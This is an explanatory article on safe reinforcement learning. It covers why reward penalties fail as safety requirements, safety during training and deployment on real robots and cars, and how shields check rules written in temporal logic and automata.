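# Safety-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World and High-Dimensional Environments

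## What does safety-aware reinforcement learning add to ordinary reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Safety-aware reinforcement learning, more often called safe reinforcement learning, adds the requirement that the program avoid certain states, such as a collision or a fall, both while it is learning and afterwards.

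### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. For a robot that delivers parcels in a town, the environment's state at each time step is the positions and speeds of the robot and everyone near it. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as a steering command. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, perhaps 10 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as a single shift.

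The agent's objective is the sum of all future rewards, which researchers call the return. From time step t onwards it is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 when γ = 0.99. As a rule of thumb, the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.95 at ten steps a second gives a horizon of about two seconds. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and many algorithms work by estimating it.

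Discounting shrinks future harms as well as future rewards. With γ = 0.95, a crash 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.6% as much as an immediate one.

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent sees the state itself in an MDP, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only an observation that depends on the state and may be noisy.

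In Atari video games, a common test bed, the full state is the console's 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*), but the player sees only a frame of 210 by 160 pixels. One frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the agent needs some memory of earlier frames. Similarly, a single image shows the delivery robot a cyclist but not the cyclist's speed or the child behind a parked van.

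### Deep learning and world models

If an environment has few states, the agent can keep a table with one row for each. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a multi-layer neural network, which can generalise from states it has seen to similar ones. This is necessary when the agent uses a camera, because even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and no table could hold a row for every possible image. Environments with observations this large are called high-dimensional. However, deep networks are hard to inspect, and most of the convergence proofs for tables do not apply to them.

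Algorithms also differ in whether they learn a model of the environment. A model-free algorithm adjusts the policy, or its estimates of value, directly from experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard choice for robots, is model-free. It runs the current policy for a while, checks which actions led to higher returns than expected, and makes those actions more probable. A model-based algorithm first learns from data how states follow one another and which rewards they bring, then uses that model to compute a policy or to search ahead. Model-free methods can need a very large number of interactions, and Murphy gives this as a main reason to learn a model when real interactions are expensive. A model can also help with safety, because it lets the agent compute where an action is likely to lead before taking it.

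A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, even when the observations are complex. From past observations and actions, it computes a latent state, a compact list of numbers that summarises them. It then predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. From each latent state, it can also predict the reward and the camera image. Because the model can take its own predictions as input, engineers use it in place of the environment during training, or to compare actions while the agent is running. Small errors compound, so the predictions get worse the further ahead they reach.

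### Why a penalty is not a safety requirement

An obvious way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does harm. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between a safe route that allows 10 deliveries an hour and a risky one that allows 12. Each delivery earns a reward of 10. On the risky route, each delivery also has a 0.001 probability of a collision, which carries a penalty of 1,000.

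The safe route yields a reward of 10 × 10 = 100 an hour, and the risky route yields 12 × (10 − 0.001 × 1,000) = 108. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the risky route and collides 0.012 times an hour, or about once every 83 hours. The agent has learned correctly, because this is the best policy for the reward the designer specified.

A larger penalty would change the choice. For a collision probability p and a penalty C, the risky route earns 12 × (10 − pC), which falls below 100 only if C exceeds 5/(3p), or about 1,667 for p = 0.001. But nobody knows p in advance, and the most direct way to measure it is to let the robot collide. It also varies with the street, the weather, and the policy, which keeps changing as the agent learns. If p is really 0.0005, the threshold doubles to about 3,333. A designer who chose a penalty of 2,000 to leave a margin would then still get the risky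 route, with a collision about every 167 hours.

A very high penalty can stop the robot from delivering at all, because no real route is perfectly safe. If the safe route has one collision in every 10,000 deliveries, any penalty above 100,000 makes each delivery an expected loss, and the robot does best by never leaving the depot. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describe both failures: too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything. They object that designers have no formula, or at least none they could check before training, for finding the penalty that would produce the level of safety they want. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalty coefficients can make the learning signal noisier and the resulting behaviour overly conservative.

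A more basic problem is that the reward does not specify an acceptable collision rate. Suppose the robot's operator would accept one collision per 1,000 hours. The robot could meet that limit by using the risky route one hour in twelve, but a penalty below the threshold makes it use that route all the time, and a penalty above the threshold makes it avoid the route entirely. At the threshold itself, every mixture of routes earns the same, so the reward does not favour the right one. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for explicit constraints, makes the general point that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a required level. Finding a coefficient that gives the right level takes repeated training. In the paper's example, a network that had to work without half of its parameters, the search took seven full runs. The paper also raises a concern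 about accountability, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning. It does not object to penalties for matters of preference.

OpenAI's release notes for *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, use a similar example, in which a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. They propose fixing the acceptable collision rate and letting the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets that rate.

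Penalties can work in principle. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in deterministic environments, a large enough finite penalty always makes the optimal policy safe wherever safety is possible, and also the best of the safe policies. But this result is hard to apply. The smallest sufficient penalty often cannot be computed, and a needlessly large one can hamper exploration. The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, which an agent does not yet have during training.

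### What the safety requirement demands

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) informally define safety-aware reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning with the added requirement that the agent visit as few unsafe states as possible. In their setup, a labelling function marks each state as safe or unsafe according to a written specification. The agent therefore has two separate signals, one for how well it does its task and one for whether it has broken a rule.

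This standard is modest because "as few as possible" sets no limit on violations and doesn't specify how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one more. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent must satisfy its safety constraints during both training and deployment. A method that cuts violations by 90% can therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

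An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can be unsafe even where accidents also reduce its reward. In 2021, Giacobbe and colleagues tested agents from five leading algorithms for Atari games against 43 safety properties they had written, most of which a sensible player would want to satisfy anyway. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 held for every agent. In the game *Assault*, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often. Not firing for a moment prevents this, but every agent let the gun overheat. Giacobbe and colleagues explain the failures by noting that training aims at a high average score, while safety concerns the worst case. Those agents are old now, but the point about the objective still applies. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 paper on humanoid robots and drones, starts from the observation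 that standard formulations do not guarantee that a learned policy satisfies safety constraints.

Avoiding unsafe states also takes more foresight than the definition suggests. A robot moving too fast to stop before a wall has not collided yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Massiani and colleagues therefore distinguish the states in which failure has happened from the larger set in which it has become unavoidable. To stay safe, an agent must avoid the larger set, but nobody labels those states in advance. This is why many methods add a shield, a component that checks proposed actions and replaces those it classifies as unsafe, and why the better shields predict outcomes several steps ahead.

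### Safety during training and after deployment

An agent can violate its specification during training or afterwards, and the two kinds of violation should be counted separately. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes the total number of violations during training from the number expected of the final policy. These numbers can differ greatly. In one of He and colleagues' test environments, a simulated car must drive up to the edge of a cliff without going over. In the milder version, where the controls stick a tenth of the time, an ordinary world-model agent with no shield had no violations in testing, but it had gone over the cliff 90 times during training, averaged over five runs. That record is excellent if the agent trains in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable if the agent trained in a real car.

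Training is the harder of the two phases because the agent learns by trial and error, so it has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability. An agent that takes ten actions a second and chooses 5% of them at random will take a random action every two seconds on average, even at the edge of a cliff. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) notes that such methods make no attempt to avoid danger, and that cleverer exploration could be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random. Engineers can program an override for each known hazard, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as the hazards are few and the designers know them all.

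An agent that avoids unsafe states in training can have more accidents later, because it has no data about those states unless it learns about them another way. He and colleagues concede that their agent must visit some unsafe states during training to learn what safety means, unless pre-training is possible. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports an experiment on a two-dimensional navigation task in which the comparison agents rarely reached unsafe states in training, did not learn to recognise them, and then crashed frequently in deployment. The paper's own method avoided this by having people judge hypothetical behaviour, so that the agent could learn about danger without visiting unsafe states.

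Training in simulation spares the hardware, but safety after deployment then depends on how closely the simulator matches the world. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected a shift towards training in the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate. Simulators are still heavily used. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports policies that were trained in simulation and then ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone with no further training on the machines. It also proves a bound on safety violations throughout training, which holds with high probability. Part of the bound shrinks to zero as the agent collects more trial runs, but the part that comes from bias in the algorithm's estimates remains.

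Safety-aware reinforcement learning can also use a controller that already works. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery controller takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region that the designer has marked as safe. On three simulated robots, this cut falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with standard PPO, with final rewards as good or better. The comparison assumes a recovery controller is already available, and on one of the robots, Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues say that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves, so they aim for as few falls as possible.

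In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do prove a safety guarantee for training, but under stronger assumptions. They argue that an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must stay within a fixed safety limit from the first episode on. Their agent starts with a cautious policy, obtained from old data or a simulator, and returns control to it whenever the harm so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future harm would exceed the limit. With high probability, this keeps every episode within the limit, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the uncertainty estimates of the agent's model are well calibrated. Wendl and colleagues see prior knowledge as a key reason why methods with guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while those that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns.

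## Where is reinforcement learning being deployed, and what safety problems follow?

Companies now use reinforcement learning to control walking robots and robot arms, and in some of the software for self-driving cars. They rely mainly on conventional safeguards: testing before release, physical barriers, human operators, and separate systems that can stop the machine. These safeguards work well when people stay out of reach and stopping is harmless, but they are weaker for machines that share space with people or keep learning after deployment.

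### Is deployment growing?

In 2021, He and colleagues wrote of a "steady trickle" of reinforcement learning systems leaving the lab. The number of robots that could use the method has risen quickly since then. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoid robots at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, built its 15,000th robot in June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

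These figures count all robots, whether or not they use learned controllers. Rachman and colleagues point out that most robots in use are still industrial machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars. Learned control is common among humanoids, however. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* calls deep reinforcement learning the emerging dominant way to control them. The company sells a humanoid robot, so it is well informed but not neutral.

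Training directly on physical robots is a newer development. In October 2025, the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reported that researchers had used reinforcement learning to fine-tune models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, but mostly in simulation, partly to avoid accidents. By May 2026, two companies had published results from reinforcement learning on real robots, one of them using a fleet of 16. AgiBot had also tried real-world reinforcement learning on a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, according to The Robot Report. In April 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced that its robots were working beside human operators on Longcheer's tablet production lines.

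### Training in simulation and testing before release

Spot is a four-legged robot that inspects factories and other industrial sites. Its original controller used a model of the robot's physics to predict the results of dozens of possible step patterns and chose the one with the best score. Spot averaged hundreds of hours of walking between falls with this controller, but when engineers changed the scoring to fix one kind of fall, they risked making the robot worse in other situations. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains how the company added a learned policy in software version 4.0. The policy handles the part of walking that was hardest to program, and the conventional controller still does the rest.

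Boston Dynamics trained the policy for its four-legged robot, Spot, in more than a million simulations with randomly varied stairs, terrain and friction. NVIDIA notes that a four-legged robot still learning on real stairs can damage itself and its surroundings. If Spot falls, it may need repairs and a visit from an operator.

The main safeguard for Boston Dynamics' Spot robot is testing. Engineers first compare a new policy with the old controller in hundreds of simulated scenarios, then run it on a test fleet that operates around the clock and totals more than 2,000 hours a week. If they can reproduce a fall in simulation, they add it to the training or test scenarios. Customers get the policy only after thousands of hours of simulated and real walking. The company reports that Spot now falls less often.

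This process finds common failures much more reliably than rare ones. At 2,000 hours a week, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours would show up about once a year. That may be acceptable if the fault only dents a robot, but not if it could injure someone.

Agility Robotics also trains in simulation. Its humanoid robot, Digit, carries loads in warehouses and factories, and a neural network coordinates its whole body. The network trains for decades of simulated time in three or four days, then runs on the real robot with no further training. Digit is about as tall and heavy as an adult, and Agility says that above all the robot must never fall.

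Agility Robotics does not rely on the network alone for safety. *Built for the Real World* describes a separate onboard safety computer that intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Staff can also intervene with a handheld control. Because these measures could not guarantee people's safety, every Digit robot in the field has worked behind physical barriers.

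Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. An earlier version of Digit, a two-legged robot, relied on an external safety controller, and if communication failed, the robot fell over, which created a new hazard. Digit now has a stop that keeps the motors powered while it slows down and only then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains.

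Agility now wants to remove the barriers. Its fifth-generation Digit, unveiled in September 2026, uses sensors and AI to detect people, then moves away, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Without a barrier, a person's safety depends partly on a detector that can make mistakes, whereas a barrier works whether or not the robot detects anyone.

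In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne also trained a policy in a simulator, then used it to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in an experimental fusion device. Losing control of the plasma in a small research machine usually just ends an experiment that lasts a few seconds, but in a reactor the size of a power plant it could damage the walls.

### Learning on real robots

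Some robots now learn from their own attempts at real tasks. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained pairs of fixed robot arms to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The robots start from a policy that imitates human demonstrations. They attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes. The company then retrains the policy on the whole batch of data and repeats the process.

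On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot setup made espresso for 13 hours straight. Failures are usually minor, such as spilled coffee or a badly folded shirt. Exploration is also mild because the robot already behaves sensibly when training starts and finds new behaviour mainly through small random variations and the operator's corrections.

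However, the reward has no separate term for safety. The robot loses one point per time step, plus a large fixed penalty if the attempt fails, so it loses about as many points for running out of time as for spilling hot coffee. This is reasonable for measuring how well a robot makes espresso, but it does not particularly favor the harmless failure over the dangerous one.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by updating the policy while the robots are at work. Its 16 two-armed robots share one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. Data from every robot goes into a common pool, and the fleet periodically receives an improved policy. Operators can intervene but don't have to. The reward is even simpler, with 1 for a success and 0 for everything else. The average success rate reached 95%, usually after only a few hours of real-world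 practice.

Frequent updates make policies harder to test before release. Boston Dynamics can test a policy for thousands of hours because the policy stays fixed during that time. If a fleet's policy changes after a few hours of practice, earlier test results may no longer apply.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a still larger fleet of up to 96 robots pooled its attempts to improve a shared policy. The method is closely related to reinforcement learning. The robots imitate their own successful attempts, and failures determine which successes they practise most. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or two failures in 120 trials. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once per 35 hours of robot time if all 96 were running. These faults were interruptions rather than accidents, and they took up only 1.3% of total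 robot time. But an operator could not watch 96 robots closely enough to catch a dangerous movement in time.

A system with a high success rate can also make many errors. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it would make 100 daily mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

Laboratories that train robots in the real world often combine fixed limits with human supervision. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the software restricts where the arm can move but lets it rotate freely. *UniIntervene++* (2026) limits the robot's actions and lets a person override them at any time. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), a construction installer takes over when the robot is about to enter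 a situation from which it can't safely recover. The installer lets movements that are merely clumsy continue, so the robot still learns from small mistakes.

### Checking each action in cars and cooling systems

A self-driving car cannot rely on barriers, and an error can kill someone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned driving model trained partly in simulation. On the road, a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory the model proposes, as a shield does, although Waymo does not use that term.

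Waymo (2026) says its checking layer is itself an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The layer compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. The rules may be exact, but a learned component can still misjudge whether a path satisfies them, for example by failing to recognise a pedestrian. Waymo has much more real-world experience than the robot projects. By August 2026, it was drawing lessons from its first 200 million autonomous miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In the same article, Waymo's Thirumalai explains that a physical system has no refresh button, so people have to live with the consequences of its errors.

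Reinforcement learning is easier to deploy safely in cooling than in driving. In 2018, Google let a learned system control the cooling in several of its data centres. The system proposed new settings every five minutes, a local controller checked them against the operators' limits, and staff could switch back to conventional control at any time. DeepMind later used reinforcement learning to cool two commercial buildings and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. In these buildings, temperatures change slowly, a few numbers define most of the unacceptable conditions, and a proven fallback controller is available, none of which is true for a car in traffic.

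### What conventional safeguards miss

Fixed limits only work if a simple measurement captures the hazard. A limit on position can stop a robot arm from hitting the table, but not from tipping a full cup or pulling on a snagged cable. A home or a hospital has too many such hazards for engineers to write a rule for each.

Human supervision covers some of these cases, because a person can recognise a problem that nobody specified in advance. But supervisors are expensive, lose concentration and need time to react. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels about a metre before an alert operator can respond. An intervention can also cause harm if it leaves the machine in a worse position, as happened with the early Digit.

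Learned safety methods are meant to recognise these hazards without constant human attention. The need for them grows as robots learn faster in the real world, and *SEVI* (2026) calls unsafe interactions during online training a central remaining challenge. It combines a learned safety predictor that also estimates its own uncertainty with a backup policy, which reduced unsafe events in its experiments.

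### Language-model agents

The most widely used products of reinforcement learning are language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to give answers that people prefer, and to complete tasks such as writing software, in which the model acts by running commands, editing files or sending messages. For a robot, measurements such as distance, force and tilt can define many unsafe states. For a language-model agent, safety also depends on the context of an action, including the files, accounts and people it affects. Deleting a folder of temporary files is routine, unless the folder also contains the only copy of a company's records. It also matters whether the user authorised the deletion, which no sensor can measure. Some harms only appear later, as when an attacker exploits a flaw in code that the agent wrote months earlier. A labelling function would therefore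 have to account for intentions and distant consequences. Because this is difficult, developers often restrict what the agent can reach, for example by running it on an isolated computer or requiring a person's approval before it makes a payment.

### Accidents in the real world

In June 2026, news outlets reported that a humanoid robot had kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show in China. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the kick as an accident during a martial-arts display. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". Two months later, a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026).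 *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars have been involved in several incidents in which pets died.

These reports do not establish whether a learned policy caused any of the accidents. In a machine that combines learned and conventional components, investigators would need the internal records to find out which component determined the movement.

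If the engineers are right about the kick, the robot performed the movement correctly, but nothing stopped it from doing so with a child within reach.

### What the rules require

Existing safety standards mostly concern a robot's protective functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, rather than how the robot learned to move. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Such standards are voluntary in themselves, and they require protective functions to be very reliable. Automation World reports that Digit's safety computer meets "performance level d", which corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A few hundred trials on a robot fleet could not demonstrate that level for a learned policy.

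Walking robots fit poorly into the older standards because they can fall when they lose power. Agility Robotics is helping write a new one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have not kept up with the technology.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the current Machinery Directive in early 2027. It requires an outside body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. A robot's learned task policy may not count as performing a safety function if a conventional safety computer protects people from the robot, but a learned shield used for that protection may need the assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep the final safeguard simple, even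 where a learned one might foresee more hazards.

Another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will cover the use of AI in safety functions. Agility Robotics, which is contributing to it, wants manufacturers to determine how often and why their AI models fail, and to keep monitoring them after deployment in case conditions change or performance declines.

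## How is safety written so that a program can check it?

A program can check a safety requirement only if the requirement states exactly which behaviour breaks it. Researchers who build shields usually write this safety specification as a formula in logic, while those who treat safety as a cost set a numerical limit on that cost. The same robot can meet one kind of specification and violate the other.

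### Propositions and labels

A formula is built from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "collision" or "red light" that are true or false in a given state. The labelling function takes a state and returns the propositions that are true in it. For a delivery robot waiting at a crossing, it might return "red light" and "stop".

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this example of a rule for a car:

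¬collision ∧ (red-light → stop)

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The three propositions allow eight combinations of true and false, three of which satisfy the rule. In all three, the car has not collided, and it is either stopped at a red light, stopped without one, or moving without one. A program can check the rule by evaluating it on the current label, without any knowledge of driving.

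Researchers call a rule that must hold in every state an invariant. Invariants cover many hazards, but they cannot refer to the past or the future. Suppose the rule is that a car must be stationary whenever the light is red. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour when the light turns red breaks this rule immediately, because it cannot stop within one time step. The designer probably wanted something closer to "stop within four seconds of the light turning red", but no single state shows whether the car has done that.

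### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds time. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify how programs should behave. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is the infinite sequence of labels that a run of the system produces. LTL has four main operators:

| Operator | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at the next step |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
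| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

Some papers write □ for G and ◇ for F.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three classic control problems into LTL. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is `G up` ("always up"). Getting a car to the top of a hill is `F goal` ("eventually at the goal"). Swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is `F G up` ("eventually, always up").

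He and colleagues use a smaller language called syntactically co-safe LTL. It includes X, F and U but not G, and it allows "not" only directly in front of an atomic proposition. Because of these restrictions, any trace that satisfies a formula does so after a finite number of steps, whatever happens later. In their grid world, an agent must reach targets without entering red squares, and the specification is

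¬agent_in_red_square U episode_ended

This means "not in a red square until the episode ends". Without G, the rule can't be written simply as "always avoid red squares", so it uses the end of the episode as its endpoint. The formula is very slightly weaker than it sounds, because "until" only restricts the steps before the episode ends. An agent could enter a red square on the final step without breaking the rule.

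### Checking a formula step by step

To monitor such a formula, He and colleagues use progression, a technique that Bacchus and Kabanza published in 2000. After each observation, a program rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The main rules are:

- A proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on the current label.
- X p becomes p, because the next step is about to become the current one.
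- F p becomes "p now, or F p later".
- p U q becomes "q now, or else p now and p U q later".

The grid-world rule is an "until" formula, so the last rule applies. At each step there are three main cases:

1. The agent is not in a red square and the episode has not ended. "Ended" becomes false and "not in a red square" becomes true, which leaves the original formula. The agent still has to satisfy the same requirement from the next step on.
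2. The agent is in a red square and the episode has not ended. Both parts become false, so the whole formula becomes false. This is a violation, and nothing the agent does later can repair it.
3. The episode has ended. The whole formula becomes true, and the agent has kept the rule.

The monitor never has to store the agent's history, even in an episode of 500 steps, because the current formula contains everything that still matters. This is easier to see with a deadline. Suppose a robot must stop now or within the next two steps:

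stop ∨ X (stop ∨ X stop)

Here ∨ means "or". If the robot is still moving, the formula becomes stop ∨ X stop. If it is moving at the next step too, only stop is left. If it is moving at the third step, the formula becomes false. The formula therefore keeps track of how many steps the robot has left to stop.

### Bad prefixes and automata

In logic, a safety property is a rule for which every violation shows up within a finite number of steps. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of a safety rule, which is any rule that prevents harm. The steps up to the violation form a bad prefix, meaning that the rule stays broken however the sequence continues. For "never collide", any sequence that contains a collision is a bad prefix.

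Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this class is fairly broad. It includes deadlines, such as "every request must be answered within five time units". It does not include liveness properties, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", because a drone that has not arrived might still do so. The formal terms do not always match everyday usage. "Deliver the parcel within 30 minutes" is a safety property, while "after a fault, eventually shut down" is not. The designer has to add a deadline to the shutdown rule to make it checkable in finite time.

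A shield can still help with some liveness properties by keeping the agent out of states from which success is impossible. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before reaching its destination.

A program can detect bad prefixes with a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one label at a time and uses a table to determine its next state. One state means "violation", and the automaton never leaves it. An invariant needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violation". Every safety property written in LTL has an automaton that recognises exactly its bad prefixes. Automata can also express some rules that LTL cannot, such as "the warning light must be on at every second step".

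Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, which presents a shielding method for rules of this kind, test two rules on the Atari game *Seaquest*. The player steers a submarine, rescues divers and has to surface to refill the oxygen tank. The first rule combines three requirements: surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen, and never be hit by an enemy. They write it as

G((surface ∧ X ¬surface) → G(surface → diver)) ∧ G ¬out-of-oxygen ∧ G ¬hit

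The part before the first arrow describes the submarine leaving the surface. The submarine starts at the surface with nobody on board, so the diver requirement should apply only once it has dived. The automaton has five states because it tracks little more than whether the submarine has dived yet.

The second rule is shorter:

G(diver → F≤30 surface)

The formula that requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver needs a much larger automaton, because the automaton has to count. One state means that no deadline is running, and 30 more record how many steps are left. That makes 31 states, or 32 with the violation state. A single countdown is enough even if the submarine picks up several divers, because surfacing by the earliest deadline also meets the later ones.

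How unsafe an agent looks depends on the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli trained a world-model agent without any safety method, and it violated the first rule at about 5 of every 10,000 steps and the second at about 18. They explain that following the first rule is close to good play, so an agent trained only to score highly mostly follows it, while the second rule often conflicts with scoring highly.

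### Combining the automaton with the environment

Suppose the submarine is deep underwater with a diver on board. With 25 steps left, it may have time to rescue another diver before surfacing, but with 10 it may have to surface at once. The screen can look the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the current state of the game cannot tell what to do.

The standard solution is to merge the environment and the automaton into a larger environment, called the product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q is a state of the automaton. When an action takes the environment from s to s′, the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves from q to q′. The automaton involves no chance, so the probabilities stay the same:

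P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the label of s′ moves the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

A product state is unsafe if its automaton is in the violation state. The rule about history thus becomes an invariant, "never enter an unsafe product state". The probability that a policy follows the original rule is 1 minus the probability that it ever reaches an unsafe state. The agent can choose its actions from the current product state alone, because the automaton's state records the relevant history.

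However, the product can be much larger than the original environment. One of the grid worlds in *RECREG* has 225 positions. One of its rules requires an agent that has reached one kind of square to get to another kind and stay there for two steps, all within 10 steps. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so the product has up to 225 × 22 = 4,950 states. That is still manageable, but an agent that learns from images cannot list its states. For *Seaquest*, Goodall and Belardinelli therefore do not build the product. A program runs the automaton alongside the game and records a cost of 1 whenever the automaton is in the violation state. The world model, which has its own memory of earlier frames, learns to predict this cost.

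### Safety for a limited number of steps

A shield that looks ahead can examine only a limited number of steps, so it checks a requirement called bounded safety. If Ψ is the rule for a single state, a trace satisfies bounded safety for n steps when Ψ holds now and at each of the next n steps.

He et al. extend this idea from traces to policies. A policy is bounded-safe if it picks a path with no violation within the look-ahead horizon whenever such a path exists. If every path leads to a violation, any choice satisfies the definition, so a robot already moving too fast to stop can hit a wall and still count as bounded-safe. A horizon that is too short can also let the robot reach that speed. For example, if the wall is eight steps away and the shield checks only five steps ahead, accelerating still passes the check.

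When outcomes are uncertain, Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 paper uses a probabilistic version:

P(Ψ holds now and for the next n steps) ≥ 1 − Δ

Here Δ is the risk the designer accepts. With n = 30 and Δ = 0.01, the agent must have at least a 99% chance of avoiding a violation for the next 30 steps. A larger Δ gives the agent more freedom to explore. The definition includes no method for calculating this probability, and an agent without a perfect model can only estimate it.

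A limited horizon is useful even when computing power is not a problem. Könighofer and colleagues note that an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen if the system runs forever. For example, a robot that takes ten actions a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each one, has a 63% chance of failing within 28 hours. Over unlimited time, its chance of failure would exceed any limit set below 100%. They suggest choosing a horizon with a practical meaning, such as the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

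But a limit on each stretch of n steps does not limit the risk of a whole episode. In an example from the same article, an agent chooses between two actions at each of four steps. Action A is safe, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1, so the agent can take B only once. However, a shield based only on future risk will allow B every time, because the agent could always take A afterwards. An agent that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

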